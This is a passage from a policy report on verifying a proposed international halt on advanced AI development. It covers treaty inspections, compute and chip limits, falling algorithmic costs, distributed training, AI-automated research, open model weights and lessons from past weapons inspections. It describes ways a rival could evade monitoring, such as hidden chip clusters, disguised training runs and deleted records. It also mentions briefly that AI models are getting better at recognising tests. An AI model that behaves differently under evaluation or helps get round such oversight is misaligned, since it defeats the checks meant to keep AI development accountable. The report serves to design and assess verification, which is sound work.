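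Inspectors could also test the organisation's AI models. If computing and research had both stopped, new models shouldn't be getting better, so an unexplained improvement would suggest a violation. It would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because researchers can't yet predict well how capable a model should be, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

### The list of approved training techniques

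MIRI's draft also tries to stop people from using forbidden discoveries. Under Article IV, anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to give the treaty body all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. The inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

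According to Scher, a rival with a small hidden cluster might discover a better training method but lack the chips to exploit it. The obvious next step would be to run the method in a large, legal data centre under an innocent description. If inspectors rejected every unlisted method, the rival would be limited to its hidden chips, and its attempt to run the method in the legal data centre would be evidence of banned research.

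The list would do nothing about methods a government used in its own secret data centre, or about training runs below 10^22 FLOP. It also depends on inspectors confirming that the chips run the approved code, which inspectors can't yet do reliably.

### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues' estimates of the number of relevant researchers range from hundreds of people to tens of millions, depending on who counts as relevant. The last column of the table gives a simple measure of the workload, assuming one interview per person per year and 250 working days a year.

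| Who would count | Rough number | Interviews per working day |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to developing the most advanced models | Hundreds (500 assumed) | 2 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 20 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 280 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | 1 million | 4,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions (10 million assumed) | 40,000 |

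Scher and colleagues based the figure of 5,000 on the 2,708 contributors named in papers and announcements for six families of models, including GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3. They rounded up to allow for companies that publish no such lists. The evidence for the size of the smallest group is weaker, such as a remark by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. The million hardware workers include everyone at companies such as Samsung and Intel, and only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers.

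Most of these people would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of what it was, and calls the figure speculative. With 5,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people working full time. They would probably be less skilled on average than the people who stopped, and short of chips. But inspectors wouldn't know in advance who was still working, so they would have to watch all 5,000.

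The size of that group depends on what the treaty forbids. If it banned only work on the largest general-purpose models, inspectors could concentrate on the few thousand people who know how to build them. A ban on making training more efficient at any scale would expand the group to tens of thousands, including university researchers and volunteers who write open-source software.

Article VIII also covers chip design and manufacturing, which could add up to a million more people. Scher and colleagues suggest watching the companies instead of their employees, which is reasonable because a few individuals can't build an advanced chip factory in secret. This wouldn't work for radically different approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain. Scher and colleagues concede that such a project might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Some of its members might never have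 worked for an AI company or attended an AI conference.

Nobody has settled where the boundary should be, and Scher's paper deliberately leaves the question open. The draft forbids methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed, but it sets no threshold for either, and researchers often can't tell whether a method qualifies until they have tried it. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the boundaries of restricted research at once when waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so a legal project could become forbidden and then be allowed again a month later.

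## Why would the range of things to be watched keep growing?

A limit on chips works only while projects below the limit have too few chips to be dangerous, and better training methods keep reducing the number a dangerous project needs. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor. An enforcer that found every set of more than 16 H100s this year would have to look for smaller sets next year to keep the same control.

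### From sixteen chips to one

If training methods become g times as efficient each year, a project that needs N chips today will need N/gᵗ chips after t years to finish in the same time. The number falls to one after ln N / ln g years. For MIRI's limit of 16 chips, that is about 2.5 years if efficiency triples each year, and just over a year and a half if it grows sixfold.

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, an amount of compute that would take 16 H100s about two years. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell threefold each year, the same 16 chips could train one in about six weeks after two and a half years of progress. A single H100 could do it in two years, leaving aside whether one chip has enough memory. After a little over four years of progress, the run would need less than 10^22 FLOP, and nobody would have to report it.

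The draft lets the treaty body lower the limit, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible next step. At a threefold gain per year, halving the limit would offset less than eight months of progress. They chose 16 partly because smaller sets are hard to find, and none of their search methods works on a single chip. Few individuals would buy 16 H100s, but one cost about as much as a car in 2025. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

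Larger systems have the same problem. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips running for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. If efficiency tripled every year, work that needs 1,000 chips today would need only 16 chips less than four years from now.

### How fast are training methods improving?

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho that covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in pre-training, the main first stage of training, halved every 8.4 months, which is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, probably from the same study.

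Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. When they instead followed the models with the best methods for their size, it fell about ninefold a year.

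The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold one. The full range for the sixfold estimate is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a capability somebody else has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the fine-tuning that follows pre-training. It may be too high, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions. Many also use more computation to answer a question, which offsets some of the apparent saving in training.

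*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The lowest estimate is based on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and includes only the gains that do not depend on the scale of training, which come to a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9 per cent a year.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Time for 16 chips to shrink to one |
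|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of scale | 31 years |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 3 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study, rounded | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.5 years |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1.3 years |
| 16- to 60-fold | MIRI, catching up | 8 months to 1 year |

The top row probably doesn't describe the clusters that matter, though it would be very good news for an enforcer if it did. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that in training runs of 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from faster hardware. But an H100 performs 10^16 operations in about ten seconds, and sixteen of them running for weeks reach scales at which the gains from algorithms are much larger. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve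 at the same rate at every scale because they lack the data to test this. None of these estimates directly measures how fast methods improve for somebody with 16 chips and a year to use them.

### Distributed training and the April 2026 amendment

MIRI's limit applies to sets of chips, so the definition of a set matters as much as the number 16. The original draft measured a set only by its total computing capacity. Chips at separate sites counted as one set only if they worked on the same task or were joined by links of more than 25 gigabits per second in total. That is slower than the links between AI machines in a data centre, but faster than almost any internet connection elsewhere. The threshold seemed safe because developers generally considered home internet connections too slow for training models.

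MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) revised this definition after a review of published research on distributed training. It kept the rules on which chips belong to the same set, but a set now also counts if it has more accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Ten chips that are each as fast as an H100 but have 160 gigabytes of memory would count under the new definition because they have 1,600 gigabytes in total. They would not have counted under the old one.

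The amendment extends registration to more hardware and gives inspectors another property of each chip to check. It came within months of the original draft, and further progress in distributed training could make another amendment necessary.

Article VIII restricts research on distributed training because a better way to train over slow connections would make two of the enforcer's methods less reliable, even if it made no model more capable. These are the size limit, which assumes that small, separate sets of chips are fairly harmless, and slowing the links inside known data centres. If slower and slower links became good enough for training, the enforcer would have to lower the 25-gigabit threshold until it covered ordinary offices and homes.

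The draft therefore restricts some research because it would make cheating harder to detect, whatever the researchers want it for. The same rule would cover a method that let several universities pool modest computers. The restriction also can't withdraw methods that are already published.

### When AI systems do the research

Many ways to detect banned research depend on people, who can talk, change jobs or fail an interview. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher argues that most secret projects will need both experts and chips until AI systems are good enough at research, and only chips after that. Anyone can copy an AI system, and Scher expects such systems to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

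He wrote in June 2026 that AI systems would probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. MIRI's draft had been based on less capable AI. According to its commentary, it was reasonable to concentrate on training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to advance superintelligence much.

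The evidence from 2026 shows fast progress but doesn't show that AI can run a research project alone. Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. For METR's software and research tasks, that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. AI companies also say that AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. An enforcer would need the details to judge which parts of a secret project still required people.

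If AI systems improve the methods that make AI systems better, the number of chips a rival needs could fall faster and faster. In Tadepalli's model, which keeps the number of chips and human researchers fixed, this requires AI to do a larger share of research tasks and also to get more done with the same chips. Greater efficiency alone would leave progress limited by the tasks that still needed humans, while automating more tasks without it would spread the same chips over more work.

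In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles both AI's efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. Tadepalli's central estimates are a 2.1-fold gain in efficiency, barely enough, and an 11-fold rise in the ceiling. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs across published estimates, though Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of acceleration. The model leaves out researchers' need for chips to run experiments, which could slow progress, and assumes that AI never automates research completely.

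The rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. In this model, efficiency mainly means how efficiently AI systems run, so it also affects what a hidden cluster could do. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, a cluster that could run ten AI researchers today could run about a thousand in five years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI progress did speed itself up, rules that were adequate at first could quickly become insufficient.

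Automation would help inspectors because, as Scher notes, intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Software could screen everything that AI models on known chips are asked to do and produce. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so he thinks this screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

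Inspectors might then have to check the models themselves. One rule Scher considers would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research skill. But no test can yet establish that a model lacks an ability, so a model with a low score might still be able to do AI research.

### Models that anyone can download

A secret project doesn't have to train its own model if somebody has published the weights of a good one. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and expect that many of them will be openly available. Two examples are DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Sixteen H100s would need eight to ten years to do that much training, but anyone with enough storage can download the result.

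Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models. Their draft tries to stop large modifications by banning any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. But 16 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks at the speed MIRI assumes. Inspectors would have no monitoring equipment on a set that small, so they would depend on the owner's honesty or on an informant.

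Published weights matter more as AI becomes better at research. Scher argues that a secret project to automate banned research would need unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Companies can guard their weights, although he doubts that their security would withstand a well-resourced state. Once a company publishes them, every possible rival permanently has one of the two things it needs, and the enforcer has to rely on finding the chips. Published models also need less computation over time to reach the same performance. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the amount needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, not counting gains from better hardware.

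### Can a research ban and an early halt stop this?

Scher and colleagues propose banning research that lets developers do more with the same chips, before AI systems can take over that research. If the ban worked and the halt came soon enough, the inspectors' task would be large but roughly fixed. They would have to watch data centres, chip factories and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, but not home computers.

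The draft also has a safety margin. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. At a threefold yearly gain, a run at the limit could match one of those models in a little over four years. If the ban slowed progress tenfold, to about 12 per cent a year, the margin would last about 42 years, and the 16-chip limit would take about 25 years to shrink to one chip.

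A ban might not slow progress that much. Scher's guess that 1 to 10 per cent would remain refers to research effort, and progress may fall by less than effort. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them may not remove nine-tenths of the progress. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of progress is proportional to R^λ, where R is research output and λ is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, to take an illustrative value, cutting research to 10 per cent would leave progress at 32 per cent of its former rate, and the limit would fall to one chip in about eight years. Cutting research to 1 per cent would bring the estimate back to 25 years. New ideas also get harder to find, which would lengthen both estimates.

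A steady average can also include sudden jumps. Another sevenfold saving, like the one from the Transformer, would immediately reduce 16 chips to little more than two.

The ban must also cover the work that drives AI progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may have come from better training data rather than new algorithms. The draft's definition of AI methods includes selecting and generating data, but Scher thinks improvements in data could be difficult to detect.

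Tadepalli's results give some support to a ban that only partly works. In the model, an enforcer can prevent runaway progress by holding back efficiency alone, however fast AI's other abilities improve. The enforcer would have to cut the number of efficiency doublings gained from each doubling of research effort by only about 6 per cent at the central estimate, but by about 60 per cent at the top of the 95 per cent interval. Efficiency would still improve under a successful cap, so the number of chips a rival needs would keep falling, but more slowly.

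The ban's most serious weakness is that enforcing it requires the visibility it is supposed to preserve. Around half of the methods in Barnett's study took about 10^21 FLOP or less to develop, a tenth of the draft's reporting threshold. If people go on developing such methods on a few unregistered chips, the number of chips needed for a dangerous project will keep falling, and the enforcer will not know how far.

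An early halt depends less on detection because it limits what rivals have to start with. Delay makes detection harder even if everyone later complies. If methods have improved threefold in the year since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, the limit would already have to fall from 16 H100s to about five to keep the same margin, or to fewer than three if methods have improved sixfold.

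## How well have inspectors found secret weapons programmes?

Nobody has yet searched for secret AI projects under an enforced halt, so the closest evidence on how many an enforcer would miss comes from searches for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors have rarely been the first to find a hidden weapons programme. Spies, exiles or defectors usually exposed it, often after many years, and inspectors then worked out what had happened.

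Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes. Under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, checks that they comply. In its original system of checks, called safeguards, a country declared its nuclear material and inspectors confirmed that none was missing. The US National Academies concluded in 2005 that such checks should detect any significant diversion of declared material, and treated secret production as a separate problem. All the programmes in the table took place outside what inspectors were checking at the time.

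| Programme | Hidden for about | What exposed it | What rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi uranium enrichment and bomb design | 10 years, to 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed | The Additional Protocol (1997) gave inspectors more information and access |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2 years, to 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Iran agreed to declare new plants when it decided to build them, but withdrew in 2007 |
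| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | Up to 7 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | The 2015 nuclear deal limited disputes over access to 24 days |
| Syrian reactor | 6 years, to 2007 | Israeli intelligence | None |
| Soviet biological weapons | 15 years, to 1989 | A defector | None; the treaty still has no inspectors |

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was an NPT member and allowed inspections of its declared material. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret, partly with calutrons, electromagnetic machines that most Western experts considered obsolete. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they had no reason to enter.

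After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council let inspectors search anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*, these discoveries prompted a far-reaching rethink of what safeguards should achieve.

The main result was the Additional Protocol, which each country may choose to adopt. Those that do also report uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can take samples and visit places other than those holding declared material, usually at 24 hours' notice.

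Iran's uranium mines show why the difference matters. According to FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, the country had publicised its Saghand mine since the mid-1990s, although it was years from opening, but kept quiet about Gchine, which was much closer to operation. Iran declared Gchine in May 2004, while it was voluntarily following the protocol. The older agreement did not require it to declare either mine.

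### Natanz and Fordow

When the exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002, Iran said it had broken no rule, because its agreement required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The two years in the table understate how long Iran's secret work on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, went unnoticed. IAEA inspectors later established that it had begun in 1985.

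Fordow, a plant built into a mountain near Qom, shows that a secret site can be detected before it is publicly exposed. Using Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018, the Institute for Science and International Security (2019) found that construction had started as early as 2002. Iran told the IAEA about the plant only days before the American, British and French leaders announced its existence on 25 September 2009, but American officials said they had known about it for several years. President Obama said its "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful programme (Iran Watch, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*).

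An intelligence agency that finds a hidden site may have good reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting a source or waiting for better evidence. But a treaty body that depends on national agencies will learn of the site only when some government chooses to tell it. MIRI's draft, which relies on intelligence for the sites that satellites can't find, would have the same problem.

### Syria and North Korea

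Syria disguised its reactor as an ordinary square building in the desert. American analysts had seen it in satellite images but recognised it as a reactor only when Israel showed them photographs taken inside. Israel bombed it in September 2007. Inspectors arrived nine months later, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but still found uranium particles. Syria refused most of their further requests. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

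North Korea is the best example of inspectors discovering something themselves. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the site and found that it must have done so several times. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The World Nuclear Association counts the case as a success for safeguards. Inspectors did detect the undeclared work, but North Korea still tested its first bomb in 2006.

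### The Soviet germ programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

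Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but it never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years. Negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001.

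This record is discouraging for anyone relying on informants. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If we assume 30,000 worked on it for fifteen years, there was one decisive defection in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 300 staff would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposure in a year. If each member instead had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, as in the earlier example, the chance of exposure would be 95 per cent. The Soviet Union is an extreme case, because it closed its borders and its scientists had no reward fund or offer of asylum, but a government hiding an AI project would also choose its staff carefully and watch them.

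### Iraq in 2003

An enforcer can also wrongly conclude that a programme exists. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned the next month, and in March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It had also established that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991.

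Inspectors on the ground were right about Iraq's weapons, unlike the agencies watching from a distance. But the inspectors couldn't prove that Iraq had no weapons, partly because it had destroyed much of its stock without witnesses or proper records. MIRI's rule on broken chips would avoid this problem by requiring certified destruction.

Part of the false evidence came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile germ laboratories and later admitted that he had made them up. A reward of millions of dollars for exposing a secret AI project would attract people who invent evidence as well as honest witnesses.

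The 1991 failure contributed to this one, because analysts who had already missed a large programme were reluctant to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had stopped. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a 2021 study by the political scientist Alexander Bollfrass, notes that another likely cause was Iraq's effort to deter Iran by keeping its capabilities unclear.

### Which error is more common?

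Researchers who have tried to count such errors disagree about whether they are usually overestimates or underestimates. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published the final version of their study of American estimates in 2014. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers sixteen of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy reasons. *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 article about Montgomery's work, reports nine overestimates in sixteen cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

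Montgomery used North Korea as his example of policy distorting intelligence. American warnings about secret uranium enrichment there became more ominous as relations worsened, and he considered them dubious. In November 2010, however, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The warnings may still have gone beyond the evidence available at the time, but the case shows how hard it is to judge an estimate's accuracy while the programme is still secret.

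Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite result after several years in government archives. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, he reports that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, though he considers Iraq in 2003 a major exception. West and East German agencies did much worse, and continental European assessments were wrong about half the time.

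The two studies probably differ partly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount judge a country's whole programme, while Bollfrass judges individual assessments, and an agency may write many correct reports about a country before making one bad mistake. An accuracy rate can also be high even if every weapons programme is missed. An analyst who said that none of today's 193 UN members had ever sought nuclear weapons would be right about 87 per cent of them but would miss all 25 that had.

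Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, written between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent of those he could test were correct, and accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to high in the 1960s. He concludes that the agencies making the assessments learned from their early failures. An AI monopoly would also be inexperienced at first, but it might not survive its early failures long enough to learn from them.

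### What makes a programme easier to read?

Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections were associated with better intelligence about the inspected country. Even inspectors who only check the accounts of declared sites make secret work nearby much harder to hide. This supports registering ordinary data centres, since the register would help intelligence agencies as well as inspectors.

Less encouragingly, he also found that agencies made more mistakes about large, complex programmes, even though they had more information about them. They also did worse with programmes that relied on imports, which is surprising because trade leaves records. For years, British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buy centrifuge parts abroad, but they still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Most countries import their AI chips, so customs records may also reveal less about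 AI projects than one would expect.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. The agencies usually described existing equipment accurately but were much worse at judging what a government meant to do with it. In 1969, British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an ordinary Indian nuclear test, though it allowed that India might prepare a single demonstration in secret. It gave no such warning before India exploded a device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and everyone knew about, but analysts had assumed that India would not use it for that purpose.

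A later American review found that intelligence collectors had largely assumed somebody else was responsible for getting hard evidence. A treaty body with separate divisions for chips, research and intelligence could easily make the same mistake.

Argentina hid an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu until it chose to announce it. The CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known of the plant since 1981, but its earlier assessments had not mentioned it, and the documents that could settle the question are still secret. A former Argentine official recalled that an American diplomat had asked to visit after seeing satellite images. "We misled him and organized a false visit in which everything was camouflaged," he said. Hiding an AI data centre would take less camouflage than hiding an enrichment plant.

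### Success for a treaty, failure for a monopoly

One reason for confidence is that few countries have the bomb. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five might have it by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers give the Non-Proliferation Treaty a pivotal role in this. But they also list failures in Iraq and Iran, unreported work in South Korea and Egypt, and North Korea's withdrawal. Outsiders discovered the Iraqi, Syrian and Libyan programmes before any of them produced a weapon, and no treaty member is known to have completed a bomb undetected.

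Detection was only one reason few countries built the bomb. Many governments never wanted it, and others relied on an ally that had it. The searchers also had plenty of time, since a bomb programme usually takes a decade or more. AI projects may take much less. The five programmes in the table stayed hidden for eight years on average. If secret AI projects came to light at that rate, an enforcer would have about a 12 per cent chance of finding one in the project's first year, compared with the 32 per cent needed for deterrence in Gan's main example. The true rate may be higher, since these cases are famous partly because they lasted so long. It may also be lower, since the average leaves out any programme that nobody has found.

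A more serious problem for a monopoly is that several countries can get the bomb even when inspectors do well by the standards of the NPT. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American intelligence agencies had thought 1953 the most likely date, while Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, predicted twenty years. South Africa later built six bombs outside the treaty and dismantled them before telling the world in 1993. The nuclear order survived these additions, but an AI monopoly meant to prevent even one rival would not survive similar ones.

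### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the suspected country has no right to refuse. Nuclear inspectors lack this power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no member of the convention has ever used it.

Members have had reasons to demand an inspection. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators later blamed its air force for chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. But a government that demands an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and invites a demand in return, so it may prefer to raise the matter privately. The unused right might still deter some cheating, but there is no way to measure how much.

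Challenge inspections would be harder to start under MIRI's draft than under the chemical treaty. A chemical treaty inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, while one under the draft would need the council's consensus. No government has ever started a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, even though any one of them can. Such inspections seem unlikely to be used much under the draft, where two rival governments must agree.

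### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors also depend on access that a country can withdraw. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and strikes hit nuclear sites again. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but no other facility. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in twenty years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, used a Council meeting in October to ask for immediate access.

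Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. By the IAEA's usual measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Seventeen months later, the agency could not say where all of it was or rule out that Iran had diverted some for weapons. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* adds that the agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in June 2025.

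Iran's government argues that no country can be expected to run normal inspections while under attack, and calls the demand "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). The argument serves Iran's interests, but the difficulty is real. MIRI's draft allows action to disrupt a forbidden project as a last resort, but an enforcer that destroys the sites it finds may lose track of the rest. Inspectors have lost 17 months in Iran, more than the 12 months Gan's leading country has to respond to cheating.

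### What would a secret AI project leave behind?

Uranium leaves evidence that is hard to remove. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can identify tiny particles and measure how enriched they are. In 2003, such samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA later traced largely to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. *IAEA Inspectors Found Radioactive Material, Violations of JCPOA in Tehran* (The Jewish Press, 2021) reports that Iran kept inspectors out of two undeclared sites for seven months in 2020, but they found uranium traces when they got in. The work there dated from around 2003.

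That persistence is why a 24-day limit on access disputes could be useful in Iran. It would be almost useless for an AI laboratory, which could delete its code and training records in an afternoon and keep a copy of the finished model on a few storage drives. The chips would remain, but nothing on them would show what they had computed.

| Evidence | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Traces after work stops | Particles that can last for decades | Files that the owner can delete or move |
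| Scarce inputs | Uranium, centrifuge parts, reactor fuel | Chips from a few factories |
| Power and heat | Large for reactors, small for centrifuge plants | Large for big data centres, small for a few hundred chips |
| People | Usually hundreds or thousands | Perhaps a few for a new method, hundreds for a leading model |
| Data traffic | Little that matters | Heavy if chips work together across sites, but a single site can stay offline |
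| Final test | An explosion that seismometers can detect worldwide | None that outsiders would notice |

Nuclear traces are much less help from a distance. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* notes that inspectors must know which site to sample. Centrifuge plants are also small. In The Daily Beast's *Iran's Nuclear Black Box*, a retired American intelligence official said that one could easily be hidden in a Tehran warehouse and that searchers had to rely more on human sources than on satellites. The National Security Archive (2012) published a report, then about fifty years old, in which an American nuclear contractor judged that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build.

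Large AI projects may be easier to find than centrifuge plants, because the biggest data centres use so much electricity. Small projects are harder to find than anything nuclear inspectors have had to look for. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few of them.

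### Which nuclear tools could inspectors reuse?

People often dismiss the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because the technologies differ so much. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets aside whether such an agency should exist and assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one. For each, she looks for an equivalent for AI models and for computing hardware. She then judges how complex it would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Three examples received different ratings:

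| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information | A shared database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because nobody's consent is needed |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information beyond what a country must declare | Developers publish computing use, outside audits and known cases of misuse | Medium, because it depends on companies' willingness |
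| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised account of nuclear material | Confidential lists of every chip and other hardware in a data centre | Low, because a central body would have to compel reports |

Monitoring public information takes little staff time. IAEA software searches news, scientific papers and social media for keywords, adds new items twice a day, and ranks them by likely relevance. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items for their assigned countries. Researchers could build a similar system for tracking AI projects without waiting for a treaty. They have already used public sources to estimate chip smuggling and to list data centres abroad. This monitoring works less well against people who avoid publishing information, but it could give inspectors a reason to look at a particular company or building.

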